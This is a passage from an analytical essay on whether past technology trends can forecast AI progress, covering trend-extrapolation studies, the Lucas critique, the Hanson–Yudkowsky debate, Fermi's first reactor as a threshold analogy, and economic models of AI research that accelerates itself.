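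Two of the jumps in the table happened in this way. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners six years later. If it had had enough range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only slightly ahead of the trend for ships. But the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles, which planes did not have until 1919. By then they were about four times as fast as liners, so sixteen years of gradual improvement appeared in the Atlantic record as a single jump. A jump was even harder to avoid with missiles, because an unpowered projectile has to start at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, and the fastest plane in AI Impacts' record for the crossing flew at 288 knots.

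These cases support Yudkowsky on the Atlantic records, but Christiano's argument still holds for aviation as a whole. The plane that made the crossing was a modified bomber, so weaker planes had been useful for years. Grace also points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the missile's jump, because rockets were improving faster than planes and the required speed was known. An AI forecaster would first have to identify a threshold comparable to the 1,600 miles or 7,000 knots in these cases.

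### How far trend forecasts miss

A forecast can also go wrong gradually, without any jump. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured how large such errors usually are. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each past year, they forecast later costs using only the six most recent years of data available at the time. They assumed that the average percentage change would continue, as in Moore's law for computer chips. This gave 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

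If costs follow a steady trend plus independent random shocks, the expected squared error of a forecast, on a logarithmic scale, is

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Here *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from estimating the trend slightly wrong, which adds more error with each year of extrapolation. With *m* = 5, the typical error is 1.1*K* after one year, 5.5*K* after ten and 10*K* after twenty. With *m* = 16, the twenty-year error falls to 6.7*K*.

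The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Some technologies broke from their trends, but not by enough or often enough to ruin the forecasts, and extreme misses were not much more frequent than the model implied. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

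Even a steady trend leaves a wide range of possible outcomes. Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, after their price had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980. Farmer and Lafond's method gives a central forecast of about $0.15 per watt for 2030, with a 95 percent range from about $0.02 to $1.10. They estimated about a 5 percent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

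The test is somewhat easier for extrapolation than real forecasting would be. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at their whole records, so they already knew that costs had eventually fallen. One of the 13 they dropped was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. They also tested only costs. Producers try hard to reduce costs, so jumps in them should be rare if AI Impacts' explanation is right.

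Wright's law bases forecasts on production instead of time. It says that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Lafond, Bailey and colleagues tested the law on 51 products and technologies. Its forecasts were about as accurate as those of the simple time trend, even though they used the actual later production figures. An earlier study by Béla Nagy and colleagues, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), found Wright's law only slightly more accurate than the time trend.

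Wright's law and the time trend perform alike because production of most of these goods grew at a steady exponential rate. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 20 percent, and cumulative production doubles every four years, both methods forecast a 20 percent fall in costs over four years. But if cumulative production starts doubling every year, Wright's law forecasts a 59 percent fall over four years, while the time trend still forecasts 20 percent. Data from years of steady growth provide almost no evidence about which forecast would be right.

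## Why trends fail when their causes change

Wright's law and a simple time trend agree only while production keeps growing at its old pace. A more damaging case came in the 1970s, when a relationship between inflation and unemployment broke down after governments began to rely on it. Robert Lucas's explanation of the breakdown, known as the Lucas critique, is the main theoretical reason to doubt that past AI progress shows how fast AI will improve once AI does the research.

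### Inflation and unemployment

The Phillips curve describes a tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. By the early 1970s, the major statistical models of the economy implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas showed how this tradeoff could disappear once a government tried to use it.

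In his model, sellers see the price in their own market but not the general price level. When their price rises, customers may want more of their product, which is a reason to produce more, or all prices may be rising together, which is not. Sellers therefore compare the rise with the inflation they expect, and treat part of any excess as extra demand:

output above normal = *b* × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

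Suppose *b* is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2 percent for many years. Output is 1 percent above normal in a year with 4 percent inflation, and 1 percent below normal in a year with none. Unemployment moves the other way, because firms need more workers to produce more. An economist who plots these years finds a reliable line and extends it to predict that 6 percent inflation would keep output 2 percent above normal. At first it does. But once sellers expect 6 percent inflation, output returns to normal, and a year with 4 percent inflation now puts output 1 percent below normal instead of 1 percent above.

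Policy also affects how much a price surprise raises output. If general and local price surprises are equally variable, sellers treat half of any surprise as extra demand. If a new policy triples the variance of general prices, they treat only a quarter as extra demand, so the same surprise raises output half as much.

Better statistics would not have prevented this mistake, because more data from before the policy change would only have given a more precise estimate of a relationship that was about to change. Accurate short-term forecasts did not show that the relationship was stable. Forecasters adjusted their equations whenever recent errors ran in one direction, which kept forecasts for the next few quarters roughly right even as the underlying relationship drifted. Lucas noted that forecasts from Phillips curves had been roughly right for the first phase of the inflation then under way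 but had missed the shift that followed.

The errors can be large. Lucas considered a tax credit for investment that a government switches on and off. Firms hurry to invest while a temporary credit lasts. He calculated that if the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one, switching it on could have about 4.5 times the effect implied by an earlier estimate that assumed the credit was permanent.

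Historical evidence supports the critique, but the critique does not let forecasters predict when a relationship will break. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith studied more than a century of British data and almost a century of American data. They found two major shifts in how wages responded, one when countries left the gold standard in 1914 and one when the postwar system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the late 1960s. But in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard (1984) found that the October 1979 change in American monetary policy had little direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982. The relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did shift substantially.

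### Moore's law with faster engineers

Yudkowsky applies the critique to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, which he takes to be 18 months. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil had a chart that projected a single trend in how much computing power $1,000 would buy, from the equivalent of one human brain to a thousand and then a billion. Yudkowsky asked him that year why the trend would stay the same once minds with a billion times as much computing power existed. Kurzweil replied that those minds would keep Moore's law going. He also seemed to suggest that the difficulty of improving chips might grow as fast as the minds improved. He was answering on the spot, and Yudkowsky allows that he may have changed his view.

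Kurzweil treated the trend as more basic than the technologies behind it because he thinks that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but its successors take over and keep overall progress exponential (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). In the 1900s, the historian Henry Adams had already extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a law of acceleration that covered thought as well, and he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

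Moore's law has survived several changes of technology, but human engineers designed every chip in the record, so we can't tell from it whether the trend would hold if the designers weren't human. Yudkowsky argues that the pace depends on how hard each improvement is and how quickly engineers can work through it. On that view, progress per year should change when the engineers start to think faster.

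The simplest way to apply this is to assume that the engineers make the same amount of progress in each month of their own working time. If they run on the latest chips, each doubling in chip speed halves the time needed for the next, as in Chalmers's speed explosion but with different numbers. The doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and so on, so infinitely many fit into 36 months. If the engineers move to better chips continuously instead of waiting for each doubling, the total falls to 26 months, by the earlier formula for hyperbolic growth.

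Neither number is a serious forecast, and Yudkowsky does not offer them as one. Engineers have to wait for experiments and factories, which don't speed up just because the engineers think faster. If 12 of the original 18 months are thinking and 6 are waiting, the doublings take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, and the interval never falls below 6. Progress therefore approaches three times its original speed instead of becoming infinitely fast. If 17 of the 18 months are waiting, even infinitely fast engineers shorten the interval by only one month. Faster thinking speeds up progress in all these cases, but the waiting time determines by how much.

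The rising difficulty that Kurzweil suggests could cancel the speedup entirely. If each doubling of computing power took exactly twice as much work as the one before, engineers who worked twice as fast each time would still need 18 months per doubling. Yudkowsky points to evidence that the work has grown more slowly than this. The chipmaker Intel has spent exponentially more on research and factories, but the computing power of its chips has doubled faster than its spending. If each doubling takes only 40 percent more work than the one before, and the engineers' speed still doubles each time, the first three doublings take 18, 12.6 and 8.8 months. Progress would fail to speed up only if chips became much harder to improve just as computers took over the research, which Yudkowsky considers an unlikely coincidence.

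He also raises the possibility that Intel adjusted its research spending to keep up with the pace the industry expected, which would weaken the argument. If so, Moore's law is smooth partly because of planning, and a company with faster engineers might use them to save money instead of releasing chips sooner. Competition would make that hard to sustain, but transistor counts alone are not enough to rule it out.

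The case for expecting a trend to change direction is clearest in an extreme example. Yudkowsky thinks that minds running a million times faster than human ones are physically possible, because nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Such minds would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so they would be very unlikely to still need 18 months to design the next chip.

### Hanson's case for the outside view

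Hanson accepts that machines could greatly speed up growth, and even forecasts an economy that doubles within weeks. But he distrusts such forecasts when they are based on new theories of how minds improve.

Part of his case comes from psychology. People who picture a project in detail, including when and how they will do each part, tend to become more optimistic and less accurate about when they will finish. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. If a forecast depends on seven steps, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all seven are right is 48 percent. People who ignore the record usually explain why their case is an exception, as investors did with internet companies in the 1990s.

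Hanson's other objection is to terms such as "optimization power" and "difficulty curve". Such abstractions are easy to invent, and if someone chose one because it fits the past, that fit is weak evidence for it. He therefore wants people to test an abstraction on cases with plenty of data before applying it to a distant future. He argues that growth economics meets this standard better because hundreds of researchers have spent decades checking its ideas against data and against one another. He later repeated the advice in *Vet Abstractions*, where he calls the use of untested abstractions his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

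The career of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, is Hanson's best example. In 1962 Engelbart proposed to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. He understood earlier than almost anyone what such tools would look like, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, though someone reasoning from causes might well have expected the feedback loop to produce faster and faster progress. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson says the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, in addition to a few big ones.

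Yudkowsky attributes the failure to weak feedback. Engelbart's tools helped the team but didn't improve the brains that designed the next ones. The distinction is sensible, and it also separates AI research from Moore's law so far. But he drew it after the outcome was known, so the example isn't evidence that he would have predicted the failure in 1962.

### Which past cases count?

Yudkowsky grants that the outside view has done well in experiments, but he objects that those experiments involved cases like this year's Christmas shopping, which is very similar to last year's. The method should work less well when a new case differs from the old ones more than the old ones differ from each other.

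The reference classes proposed for AI also lead to incompatible forecasts. Kurzweil uses Moore's law, Hanson uses the arrival of farming and industry, and an online commenter used beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky says he has no way to settle such a dispute, because each person can insist on a preferred set of cases. People also disagree about causal models, but they can at least check whether a proposed cause exists and what else it implies.

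Hanson replies that looking for causes does not remove the need for testing. A forecaster can choose among causal stories as freely as among past cases, and an untested theory is not reliable just because a new one is needed. He wants forecasters to use categories that specialists already use for other purposes, which limits the choice. He also claims less certainty than his precise forecasts suggest. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if his series of growth modes did not continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

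Specialists may have tested a theory without testing the part that matters for AI. Yudkowsky gives the example of a theory in which people create ideas by combining existing ones, three at a time. A hundred ideas then give 161,700 combinations, and a thousand give about 166 million. Nobody could explore them all, so the number of researchers limits progress. But the data can support only the claim that progress is limited by the number of researchers. Any other theory with more ideas than people to explore them would fit equally well, so the model's success is weak evidence about where ideas come from or how hard they are to find.

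Yudkowsky then asked what would have happened to Moore's law if computers had been able to run human-level researchers from 1970. Hanson pointed to his model of an economy with machine workers. Yudkowsky objected that in the model, better computers make workers cheaper and more numerous but never faster than people. Hanson replied that a simple model should combine the number of workers with their hours, training and speed into a single total for labour. Yudkowsky thinks this leaves out an important difference, since a hundred people working for a year usually achieve less than one team working for a hundred years. When he later wrote that the model seemed to treat faster and better minds as unimportant, Hanson answered that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean considering it negligible.

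By this point Hanson and Yudkowsky are both reasoning from causes, but they differ over how much untested theory to allow. The claim that faster researchers would speed up research needs very little, since people see versions of it whenever they give a project more time or better tools. The claim that a single AI could suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful needs much more. Hanson put the chance of that below 1 percent and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10 percent. The Lucas critique supports Yudkowsky on the direction of change, but not on the sudden rise of a single AI.

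### Fermi's pile

In 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi predicted a break in a trend very precisely by reasoning from what would cause it. Yudkowsky retells the story from the historian Richard Rhodes's account. Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. When a neutron hits a uranium atom, it can split the atom and release more neutrons, which can split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. Adding uranium raises *k* because a neutron then passes more atoms before it escapes.

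If *k* is below 1, every chain of splitting atoms eventually dies out. Stray neutrons keep starting new chains, so the pile settles at a steady level. With one stray neutron in each generation, that level is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

| *k* | Steady level | Generations to get halfway to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 |
| 1 or more | none | – |

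At 1 and above, the sum has no limit and the number of neutrons grows without outside help. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach this point between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. While the team added the 57th, rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, held the reaction back. On 2 December the team pulled out a rod six inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron level rose and then flattened. At 3:25 p.m., Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold before the team stopped the reaction.

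Someone who had only the earlier readings would have expected the level to flatten again, as it had after every previous pull. A physicist who knew the formula could use the same readings to predict when the pile would reach the threshold, by extrapolating one divided by the steady level, which is proportional to 1 − *k* and so falls to zero there. Without the theory, there is no particular reason to plot that quantity, or to think that zero means a runaway reaction instead of a very high plateau.

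Even someone who knows the right threshold cannot infer from it how fast growth will be beyond it. In Fermi's pile, *k* reached 1.0006, meaning each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last, so their number took about 1,155 generations to double. Most neutrons appear as soon as an atom splits, and a generation of these lasts roughly a ten-thousandth of a second. About 0.6 percent appear later, when fragments of the split atoms break down. Without these delayed neutrons, *k* would have been only 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. They lengthened the average generation to about a tenth of a second and the doubling time to about two minutes.

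If *k* had been 0.6 percent higher, the immediate neutrons would have been enough by themselves to sustain the reaction, and the reaction rate would have doubled every tenth of a second. The 14 doublings would have taken under two seconds instead of 28 minutes. A team that had kept adding bricks to see what happened could have gone from a slow reaction to a deadly one with very little warning.

Fermi therefore had to know which quantity governed the reaction, where its threshold was, how bricks and rods changed it, and how long each generation took. For AI, the corresponding quantity is how much further improvement each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky describes three broad possibilities. If this quantity is well below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. If it is slightly above 1, AI adds to growth gradually, as ordinary investment does. If it is far above 1 and each round is short, the result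 is an intelligence explosion.

The length of a round of improvement can matter more than its size. An AI that improves its own code by 0.1 percent every hour would be about 6,300 times better after a year, far more than the 100-fold gain from a hypothetical chip factory that takes a year to build. This assumes that the AI keeps finding improvements of the same size, which nobody has shown.

Researchers don't understand minds as well as Fermi understood neutrons, so Yudkowsky does not claim that they can forecast AI as precisely as Fermi forecast the pile. He also says he is not arguing by analogy. An AI might look for ways around an obstacle, whereas uranium does not try to push a cadmium rod back out. The pile illustrates what kind of knowledge such a forecast requires, and most of that knowledge is still missing for AI.

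The threshold is especially hard to locate. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, written for the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, accepts that a trend line straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. But nobody can tell in advance what an AI with a given perplexity score will be able to do.

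### Conditions for forecasting a break

Economists who study failed forecasts reach a similar conclusion. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016), in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, argue that a flawed model rarely causes a forecast to fail badly by itself, but that structural breaks do, especially when the average level of something shifts. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, list what it takes to forecast such a break:

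1. The break has causes that come before it.
2. Relevant information about those causes exists.
3. The forecaster has that information in time.
4. The forecasting model includes it.
5. There is a workable way of choosing the right model.
6. The forecast is accurate enough to be useful, and its margin of error is known.

Forecasters missed the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake and the tsunami it caused for different reasons. Nobody had information that would have predicted the earthquake. Once it had happened, instruments could have tracked the wave and warned people on distant coasts, but those instruments were in the Pacific, not the Indian Ocean.

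The information that explains ordinary changes in a trend is often of little use for predicting a break. Economists can usually explain how much money people in Britain hold from incomes, prices and interest rates. After the Banking Act of 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on current accounts, people held different amounts at the same incomes and prices. Reading the bill would have helped economists predict this change, whereas a better model of incomes would not. Some people may also have the information needed to predict a break when others don't. A Maori watching the sea in early October 1769 could not have foreseen Captain Cook's arrival, but an observer on the Moon with a good telescope could have.

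A trend can also break suddenly when an ordinary change crosses a threshold. A bank with assets of $100 million and debts of $95 million can stay open if its assets lose 4 percent of their value, but a 6 percent loss would bankrupt it. Lehman Brothers may have failed in this way in 2008. An AI feedback loop could have a similar threshold, so progress could change suddenly even if computing power and research spending did not.

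Castle, Fawcett and Hendry say they know of no clear economic example in which anyone met all these conditions and forecast a break. Some causes of the financial crisis, such as risky mortgages, were visible beforehand, but others, such as large loans that banks kept off their balance sheets, came to light only later. Still others were decisions that officials could have made differently. People may also act on a forecast and so make it false. If AI companies slowed down because someone had predicted an intelligence explosion, and none occurred, the prediction could still have been reasonable.

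Some warning signs may work even if nobody knows the mechanism. In Fermi's pile, the neutron level settled more and more slowly as *k* approached 1, as the last column of the table shows, and an observer could have noticed this without knowing about neutrons. Ecologists and climate scientists look for similar slowing in lakes and ice sheets that may be near a tipping point. But the signal requires a system that normally settles back after a disturbance, and AI progress has no level to settle back to. A break that comes from outside, like Cook's ship, also gives no such signal. A more modest approach is to detect a break soon after it starts. Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, look for a run of forecast errors that all have the same sign and keep growing. If a measure that used to rise by 10 points a year starts to rise by 15, the old trend line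 is 5 points too low after one year, 10 after two and 15 after three. This method needs several observations, so it would be of little use if an intelligence explosion ended before the next measurement.

### Whose predictions held up?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated these questions in 2008 and made a number of side predictions, which readers have since gone back to score. Five are reasonably clear:

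| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| What comes first, brain emulations or other AI? | Probably emulations | Probably other AI | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs converge | Hardly at all | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one system spread to others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
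| Does AI depend heavily on computing power? | Yes | Much less than on algorithms | Hanson |

Hanson was most clearly right about computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, but developers made much of their progress by training neural networks on vastly more hardware. Hanson was also right that designs would converge, since most leading systems now use variations of the transformer. Readers disagree about whether AI systems can easily share what they have learned, because developers usually train new models from scratch instead of transferring knowledge from old ones.

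Other predictions are harder to score. Hanson expected AI to need accumulated human knowledge, while Yudkowsky expected a good design to manage without much of it. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying human games, which Yudkowsky counted in his favour. But language models, which can do far more, learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

A score of three to two is almost no evidence of who is the better forecaster, because with five questions someone has to win at least three. It is also weak evidence about their methods. Hanson's successes on shared designs came from economics, and Yudkowsky's mistake about computing power came partly from his own theory of how human brains surpassed chimpanzee brains, so both fit Hanson's warning about untested abstractions. But Hanson expected emulations first partly because he relied on trend projections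 and the opinions of experienced AI researchers, as an outside view recommends. Yudkowsky was right to reject Cyc, and he did so because of his own view of what it means for a program to know something.

The Lucas critique implies that progress should speed up when AI takes over much of the research, but none of the five predictions tests this. Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine workers to speed up growth, so even a clear speed-up would not show which of them had the better method. To show that, the speed-up would have to come at a pace that only one of them had predicted, and Yudkowsky declined to give a number.

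## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

Fermi could predict when his nuclear pile would run away because he knew which quantity had to pass 1. Cunningham and colleagues propose a similar quantity for AI research. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems do more research, and more research leads to better algorithms. The quantity is the product of the strengths of these links, and progress keeps speeding up by itself only if that product is large enough.

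### Three elasticities

The model measures algorithms by their efficiency. If a new method reaches the same level of capability with half the computing power for training, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. By one measure it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, since developers can now match the language model GPT-2 with a 700th of the training it once took. Three elasticities then describe the loop:

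- The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually results from 1 percent more research effort.
- The capability response is the percentage gain in AI capability from 1 percent more algorithmic efficiency.
- The effort response is the percentage gain in research effort from 1 percent more capable AI.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the stock of chips and other outside inputs stop growing. It requires

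return to research × capability response × effort response > 1

Suppose a new algorithm raises efficiency by 10 percent, and the better AI adds 8 percent to research effort. If the return to research is 1.5, that effort eventually raises efficiency by another 12 percent, and the next two rounds add about 14 and 17 percent. Each gain is 1.2 times the previous one because the product of the three elasticities is 1.2. If the return is 1, the product is 0.8, and the later gains shrink to 8, 6.4 and 5.1 percent.

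Feedback can speed up progress a great deal even when the product is below 1. If outside inputs grow steadily, a product of 0.5 eventually makes efficiency grow twice as fast as it would without feedback, by the same arithmetic as in Fermi's pile. The doubled pace of improvement that METR reported at Anthropic in November 2026 therefore doesn't show by itself that the product is above 1.

### Returns to research effort

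The return to research comes from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced for innovation in general. If *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is research effort,

*dA/dt* = *c* · *E^λ* · *A^(1−β)*

The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up discovery. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. If it is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The return to research, *r*, is *λ*/*β*. If researchers don't duplicate any work, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

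Much of the debate is about whether *r* is above 1. The general condition reduces to this when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency then halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, so the developer can run twice as many. Research effort therefore rises in proportion to efficiency, and the capability response times the effort response equals 1.

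The next table assumes no duplication and a first doubling that takes six months.

| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 1.35 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Length of the fifth doubling | 20 months | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| Time to a 32-fold gain | 59 months | 30 months | 20 months |
| Time to a 1,024-fold gain | 27 years | 5 years | 26 months |
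| Time to an infinite gain | never | never | 29 months |

With *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes 1.59 times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 0.79 times as long. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much work as the last, so even with twice as many researchers it takes 1.35 times as long.

Chan and colleagues take their range for *r* from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). In that paper, Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for three areas of AI, measuring research effort by the number of people who publish in each area. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent credible intervals for two of the areas extend below 1, and the widest interval runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

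Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Progress then reaches ten times its present speed after about 17 months, if nothing else slows it down. Their average for *λ* is 1.40, which would mean that twice as many researchers make discoveries 2.6 times as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) notes that economists normally put *λ* at 1 or below. With the same *r* and a *λ* of 1, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months, and with a *λ* of 0.5 it takes 44. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates also depends on *λ*.

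### Is the loop strong enough yet?

People still do part of the research, so the general condition is the relevant one for now. Cunningham and colleagues use rough estimates for its terms. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. Their capability response of 6.5 means each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

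They had almost no direct evidence for the effort response, so they calculated the value needed to meet the condition, which is 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. Each ECI point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 percent, and at that rate a gain of 4.5 points would double research effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15 percent more productive.

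The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which makes the product of the three elasticities about 0.56.

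The 9 percent is also an average over the 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last nine, each of those raised productivity enough to meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But research also needs chips. One estimate they cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training leading models. If labour has the same weight in research, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point.

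The threshold also depends on the return to research. Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Chan and colleagues calculate it for other values, but it is simply 1 divided by 6.5 times the return:

| Assumption | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.83 | 18% |
| Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 1 | 15% |
| Lowest central estimate of *r* | 1.2 | 12.8% |
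| Highest central estimate of *r* | 1.9 | 8.1% |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year | 2.1 | 7.3% |

The rows with yearly growth use published estimates of algorithmic progress and keep the growth of research effort at threefold. A 9 percent gain per point would already be enough with the highest *r* or with tenfold yearly progress.

That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the *r* rows combine numbers that measure different things. Ho and Whitfill's *r* counts only researchers as research effort, while Cunningham and colleagues also count the chips that run experiments and AI researchers. When researchers and chips both increase, dividing progress by the growth in researchers alone credits the researchers with what the chips contributed. Ho and Whitfill's *r* also comes from publications in three fields, while the return of 1 comes largely from growth in AI companies' staff and in the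 world's supply of AI chips.

We can also estimate the effort response by asking how many extra copies of the old model would be as useful as a better one. Older data cited by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that one ECI point is worth 16 to 35 percent more copies. Extra copies raise research effort only in proportion to their share of research spending. At 35 percent, AI companies would have to spend just over half their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the 15 percent threshold, and at 16 percent even the whole budget would fall slightly short.

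Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but it seems to be rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If running AI researchers were the only cost of research, the lower figure would make research effort rise almost exactly one for one with efficiency, as the condition *r* > 1 assumes. The higher figure would make it rise almost twice as fast as efficiency.

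### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that any of these loops could run for long. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are gone after a while and each further catch takes longer. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the semiconductor industry put vastly more labour and money into research, while the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that using AI as the researcher would not help, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research.

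Thorstad is right about the trend, but the models already include it as *β*. Acceleration depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of research, and Moore's law is an encouraging case. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or about four doublings. That makes *r* roughly 5, which fits Yudkowsky's point about Intel's spending. Progress on chips still didn't accelerate, because faster chips did not produce more engineers.

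Thorstad also argues that even slowly diminishing returns become a large obstacle over many rounds of self-improvement. In the example with *r* = 1.5, the next doubling after the first ten takes about 100 times as much work, but there are 1,024 times as many researchers to do it. Diminishing returns stop the explosion only if the work required grows faster than the number of researchers, which happens when *r* is below 1. Even if *r* starts higher, it must eventually fall below 1, because algorithms can't become more efficient forever.

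Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom is more successful. Bostrom described a model in which an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The model requires improvements to get easier in proportion to the AI's intelligence. Bostrom supported this by supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant design effort. In an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad points out that the effort was nowhere near constant. It rose eighteen-fold, which shows that chips got harder to improve.

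### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas as well as chips to run on. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, OpenAI would have enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers (the plausible range is 2 million to 200 million). But the supply of chips for experiments would not grow to match. Experiments already use most of the computing power for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs.

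How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists often use a formula of this kind, where *L* is labour and *K* is computing power:

research effort = (½*L^ρ* + ½*K^ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

*ρ* (rho) is 1 if researchers and chips can replace each other perfectly, and falls as each becomes more dependent on the other. When *ρ* is 0, the formula becomes √(*LK*). The table shows how much research speeds up if the number of researchers rises and computing power stays fixed.

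| *ρ* | Twice the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.33 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.2 | 1.40 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0 | 1.41 times | 32 times | no limit |
| 0.2 | 1.43 times | 96 times | no limit |

*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a *ρ* of −0.2 to show how economists could argue that limited computing power will prevent an explosion. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. A year's progress would still take less than two weeks, but progress could not keep accelerating.

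The table also shows why *ρ* is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But doubling the number of researchers produces a gain of 40 percent if *ρ* is −0.2 and 43 percent if it is 0.2, and no manager could tell those apart. The difference becomes obvious only if the number of researchers rises far beyond anything in the data.

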